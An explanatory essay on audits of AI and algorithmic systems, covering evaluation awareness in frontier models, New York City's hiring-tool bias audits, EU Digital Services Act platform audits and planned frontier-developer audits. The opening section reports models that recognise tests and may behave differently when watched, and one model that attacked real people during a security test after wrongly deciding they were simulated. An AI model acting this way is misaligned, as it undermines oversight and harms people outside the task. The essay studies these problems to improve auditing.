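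A more difficult problem is that some models can detect when they are being tested, and might behave differently during an audit than in normal use. Volkswagen's cars were programmed to do this during emissions tests, but a language model might do it even if nobody programmed it to.

Suppose a model passes all 30,000 test cases but identifies 90% of them as possible tests. The other 3,000 results alone would support a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000, instead of the 1 in 10,000 supported by the full set.

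That is close to the worst case, because a model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examined the internal state of Mythos 5.2 in its automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without this information, an auditor doesn't know how far to discount a good result.

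A model can also mistake reality for a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests leading models before release. In July 2026, during one of its security tests, an earlier model, Mythos 5, tried to attack real people unrelated to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model frequently gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

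Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight then, because the suspicion may be causing it. An auditor should report any serious fault found in a test and, if there are none, also report how often the model seemed to recognise the test.

AI systems may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how this could happen. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (December 2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

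Auditors can make tests more realistic, for example by using real requests with the personal details removed. With white-box access, they can also look for signs that the model suspects a test, even when its answers don't reveal this. Logs of real use are better still, because they record what the model did when nobody was testing it. But a company that opens them to an auditor has to protect its users' privacy, and the auditor may have to search hundreds of millions of transcripts to find a few failures.

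## What happened when audits were made compulsory?

New York City has required employers to commission audits of their hiring software since July 2023, and the EU's largest online platforms published their first compulsory audits at the end of 2024. Both laws have revealed information that companies would probably have kept private. But most of the New York employers that researchers checked had published no audit, and auditors in Europe were most cautious about the more important duties. Compulsory audits for the companies that develop the most capable AI models are still mostly at the planning stage.

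### What New York's law requires

New York City's Local Law 144 lets an employer use an automated hiring or promotion tool only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received notice, according to the city Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that the auditor must be independent and that the employer must post a summary of the results on its website.

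The auditor compares groups by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group that does best. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, give an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the tool advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is

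0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8

Under the four-fifths rule, American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group. This is only a rule of thumb, so a lower ratio doesn't prove illegal discrimination and a higher one doesn't rule it out.

Local Law 144 sets no passing score, at 0.8 or any other level. An employer whose tool advanced women at half the rate of men could comply by publishing that figure and keep using the tool, although it might be breaking other laws against discrimination. Under the reasoning described in *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), applicants would avoid employers with biased tools, employers would look for fairer ones, and the threat of a discrimination case would add pressure. This works only if people can find the audits and the numbers in them are meaningful.

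### What an impact ratio can hide

With 100 applicants in each group, luck can change the ratio a lot. If the tool in the example had advanced one woman fewer, the ratio would have been 0.78. Even a tool that gave every applicant the same 50% chance would give one of the two groups a ratio below 0.8 about one time in ten. A ratio just under 0.8 is weak evidence that the tool favors one group at a small employer, but much stronger evidence at an employer with 100,000 applicants.

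Missing information can matter more than luck. Many applicants don't state their sex or race, and the auditor leaves them out of the calculation and reports only how many there were. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far these people could move the result. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and *x* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere between

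*s* / (*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

The limits are calculated as if all the unknown applicants belonged to the group and the tool had either rejected them all (the lower limit) or advanced them all (the upper limit).

Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, and another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. The published ratio for women is a comfortable 0.9, but the table shows how it could differ if the sex of those 20 were known.

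| Who the 20 unknown applicants were | Women who advanced | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in the published audit | 45 of 100 | 0.90 |
| 10 women, all rejected, and 10 men, half of them advanced | 45 of 110 | 0.82 |
| 20 women, all rejected | 45 of 120 | 0.75 |
| 20 women, all advanced | 65 of 120 | 1.08 |

Thirteen rejected women among the unknown applicants would be enough to take the ratio below 0.8. That is an unlikely extreme, and Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that their own bounds are too. Still, 83% of the audits they collected were missing the sex or race of some applicants, and a few were missing it for most. In the audits that disclosed how many applicants were unknown, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. When the researchers assumed that unknown applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the others,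 the figure was 28%.

Some tools score each applicant and let the employer choose the cutoff. For these, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women do, so the ratio of the women's share to the men's is a perfect 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and these are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.33. The audit would be correct and complete under the law but miss this discrimination.

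The data may also have little to do with the employer. An auditor may pool records from several companies that use the same tool, so a supermarket chain could post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found results in reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington that seemed to come from the same analyses. If there isn't enough real data, the auditor may use test data instead. In one case the auditor had produced the applicants' scores with a random number function, so the scores would not favor men or women even if the hiring tool did.

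Companies advertised their results despite these weaknesses. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version didn't show how many applicants were in each group.

### What employers published

In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices. The students spent up to half an hour on each employer, as a determined job seeker might, and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

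The other employers weren't necessarily breaking the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, and others may have posted an audit that the students didn't find. Many may have decided that the law didn't apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer should have had one. The researchers contacted the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't cover them.

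An employer can easily reach that conclusion, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Two supermarket chains could buy the same program and only one would need an audit, because the other says its recruiters treat the score as one of several equally important factors. So an employer can avoid an audit by having a person in the loop, much as a company can avoid the GDPR's rule on decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The recruiters may follow the score nearly every time, but nobody outside the company would know without an audit or an inspection.

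Gerchick and colleagues searched more widely and for longer. By early November 2024, after hundreds of hours, they had found 44 reports covering 116 audits, from 31 organisations. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. An industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The gap between these figures doesn't show how many companies broke the law, since much of that software may fall outside it.

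The reports were hard to find partly because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers also posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, although an employer that had stopped using its tool wouldn't have needed one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws make employers send every audit to the regulator, which would publish them all in one place in a standard format.

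Wright and colleagues found that only nine of 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, while Gerchick and colleagues found at least one such ratio in 53% of audits. Both findings can be true, because each audit contains a ratio for every group and combination of groups. Wright and colleagues' 13 distinct reports had about 30 ratios each, so the nine low ones could have been spread over most of the reports. The share of low ratios therefore doesn't show how many audits had at least one.

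Employers may also have published mainly the good results. In a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8 for some group, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. The fine for a violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues suggest that a cautious lawyer might advise a client to risk the fine, because a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

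One company told the researchers that it used automated hiring tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York. The law therefore changed how at least this company hired. Nobody knows whether its recruiters discriminate less than the software did, and no law requires employers to audit their recruiters for comparison.

### How the city enforced the law

Local Law 144's fine of $1,500 a day deters employers only if they expect to have to pay it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published report 2024-N-6 on New York City's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025. DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective".

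The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and whether the results were properly public. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting, which sells such audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

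The 32 companies the department checked came from lists that researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled of employers with published audits. The sample could therefore include only companies that had at least tried to comply, not those that ignored the law completely.

The department relied mostly on complaints and received very few. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's public hotline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Better call routing would help, but applicants also have to know that a tool rejected them, so an employer that fails to give notice of its tool is less likely to face a complaint about it.

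In Mayuga (2025), *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, the department's head at the time told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The lack of expertise mattered because checking whether an auditor handled missing data properly takes statistical skill. The department had the same difficulty as an organisation that appoints an untrained overseer. The city's technology office did have the expertise, but the Comptroller found that the department had hardly used it.

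The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. Given null compliance, nobody can see such evidence without investigating employers that have published nothing. The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and demonstrations of the tools. But it left the main weakness in place. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why there were so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate fully the potential violations that the Comptroller had found.

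Enforcement could still become stricter. A new commissioner, Sam Levine, took over at the start of 2026, known for pursuing companies at the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency. In May, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026) reported an authorised staff of 561, the department's highest ever, and listed many cases against delivery apps, restaurants, car dealers and others, none of them under Local Law 144. In November, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) named algorithmic decision-making among the department's early priorities and advised companies to list their automated hiring tools. This is a law firm's forecast, and the department's hiring cases so far show little sign of it.

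The city council is considering a much stronger requirement in Introduction 2602, a bill it discussed at a hearing in October 2026. The bill would require third-party validation before a company could market, sell or deploy an AI system. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects in Tomkowitz (2026), *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, that the bill doesn't properly separate risky systems from harmless ones and could work like an approval scheme. It also wants lawmakers to publish standards before they enforce any. Its members would gain from a weaker bill, but experience with Local Law 144 gives some support to its point about standards, since auditors disagreed on how to calculate the impact ratio. The ratio can't exceed 1 under the law's definition, but 54% of the audits contained at least one that did.

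### Yearly audits of the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms and search engines, avoids null compliance because the European Commission names the very large services, meaning those with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. A service such as TikTok therefore can't decide for itself that the law doesn't cover it. Article 37 requires each of these services to have an independent audit at least once a year.

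The auditors have a much bigger job than in New York. They check whether a platform meets all its main duties under the Act, from content moderation and advertising to the systems that recommend posts and videos (Zornetta 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*). The platform must give them access to its data and premises. They must have the right expertise and no conflicts of interest, and can't audit the same platform indefinitely. But the platform chooses and pays the auditor. For each duty, the auditor's opinion can be "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", according to Google's (2025) response to its own audit.

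Three large accounting and consulting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, carried out 17 of the first 19 audits. The overall results were fairly harsh, though such firms might be expected to go easy on big clients. According to Compact (2026), every audit in the 2024 round except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. In the 2025 round, 19 of the 23 services covered by the law received negative opinions. Content moderation drew the most, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports*, which is partly a review of the firm's own work. These results are a good argument for outside audits, since few companies would announce their own breaches of the law.

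The auditors were much more lenient on the most important duties. Articles 34 and 35 require platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to public health, elections or fundamental rights. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, read all 19 reports from the first round and found that most opinions on these articles were positive or positive with comments. Only one platform, X, received any negative ones.

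This pattern probably reflects what is easy to check. An auditor can check whether a platform sent users a required explanation, but there is no agreed measure of how much a recommendation system may legally distort public debate. Auditors therefore mostly checked procedures, such as whether the platform had written a risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. Knight Capital reviewed its trading controls in much the same way before its router failed.

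Albert gives the example of the duty to assess risks before launching a feature that could have a critical impact. In at least three audits, the auditors recommended clearer internal policies on when to make such an assessment, but didn't say whether any particular feature should have had one. To do that, they would have had to decide what counts as critical, which the platforms are largely free to define themselves.

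The DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) likewise criticises auditors for their reluctance to interpret the law and to examine recommendation systems meaningfully. But it finds some disclosures useful, including the benchmarks platforms had set for themselves. Once a benchmark is public, others can argue that it is too low.

### The auditor that X replaced

The first auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok declined to give an opinion on some of the systemic risk duties because of ongoing Commission investigations. An industry group to which the big audit firms belong had recommended this, arguing that the Commission may have evidence the auditor hasn't seen. Albert suspects that the firms also worry about being sued if the Commission later contradicts them.

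The concern is understandable, but an auditor could give an opinion based on the evidence it has and state that an investigation is under way. Financial auditors also work without knowing what the police may have found. If auditors give no opinion whenever the Commission investigates, the public learns the least from independent audits about the platforms that have given the most cause for concern.

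FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, ignored the recommendation. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, advertising and use of data affected systemic risks. X said it had a separate assessment of the risks from data, but didn't produce it. FTI also objected to X's policy of leaving some borderline posts online while showing them to fewer people. X had counted this only as a way to reduce risk, and FTI expected it to consider that these posts might also cause harm.

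The audit revealed that X wouldn't provide a missing document, as an audit is supposed to do. Outsiders could have read X's published risk assessment, but they couldn't have asked for the document.

The Act requires platforms to respond publicly to their auditors' recommendations. X said it wouldn't carry out those on systemic risk, citing the investigation and uncertainty about what the law required. It then hired another firm, BDO, for the second round. BDO belongs to the industry group and gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

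X was entitled to change auditors, and Laux recommends regular rotation. But rotation makes auditors more independent only if the date is fixed in advance or someone other than the company makes the choice. When a company can drop an auditor after a critical report, other auditors learn that such a report may lose them a client. Albert found that only two of the 19 platforms had changed auditors for the second round, so it would be unfair to conclude that platforms routinely drop critical auditors. The other auditors had also given their clients less reason to replace them.

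The Commission doesn't depend on the auditors. In December 2025 it fined X 120 million euros for breaching transparency rules, after its own two-year investigation. At that time it hadn't reached a decision on X's systemic risk duties or formally commented on whether auditors may withhold their opinions. If it ruled that they may not, it would remove one of the biggest gaps in the audits without changing the law.

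Platforms began publishing the third round of reports in late 2026. The reports are so long and legalistic that Scott and Jahangir built a library that people can search with an AI assistant, which cites the page each passage comes from (*5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, 2026). New York's audits, by contrast, are often only a few tables long, but they take hours to find.

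In August 2026 the Commission listed ChatGPT as a very large search engine, according to Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*. The Act's extra duties begin four months after a service is listed, so ChatGPT's first audit is still to come. Its auditor will have to judge whether OpenAI has dealt properly with systemic risks, a question that auditors of other services have mostly avoided.

### Audits of frontier developers

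An audit under the Digital Services Act examines a service that the public uses, so it may not cover a model that a company keeps for its own staff, or the model's safeguards against theft. Several governments want outside checks on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, but most of these checks haven't started.

Illinois has made the firmest commitment to compulsory audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), describes the state's SB 315 as the first American state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits start in 2028. California's law, already in force, and New York State's, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

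The federal government's timetable is faster but not legally binding. In *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), Reuters reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. This puts into practice a voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September.

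The White House wants minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies may therefore have to choose their auditors before anybody knows exactly what the auditors will check.

| Audit requirement | Who it covers | Legally binding? | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Yes | In force since July 2023 |
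| EU Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Very large platforms and search engines | Yes | In force, with the third round of reports appearing |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Yes | Signed, with audits from 2028 |
| White House accord | Six companies | No | Auditors promised by December 31, 2026 |
| New York City's Introduction 2602 | AI systems before sale or use | It would be | Proposed |
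| AVERI's assurance levels | Frontier developers | No | Proposed |

The last row refers to the four levels of assurance that Brundage and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Brundage founded AVERI, an institute that promotes independent audits of frontier AI. The levels would help because, under both existing laws, readers can't tell from the word "audit" how deeply the auditor looked. A company could honour the White House accord with an audit at level 1 or the more demanding level 2, and either way the public would hear that it had an outside auditor. If Illinois or the White House required auditors to state the level, readers could tell the difference.

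Frontier audits should be easier to enforce than New York's in one respect. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so a regulator can list them by name, as the Commission does with platforms, and none could plausibly claim not to use AI. The regulator would also need to read only a few reports a year, although each would take far more expertise to assess than a table of impact ratios.

The choice of auditor will be harder to get right. Few organisations can evaluate the most capable models, so a developer that dismissed a critical auditor might struggle to find another. That could protect auditors, but they would still depend on the developer for access. Illinois has until 2028 to settle who may choose and replace the auditor, and X's change of auditors is a reason not to leave that decision entirely to the companies.
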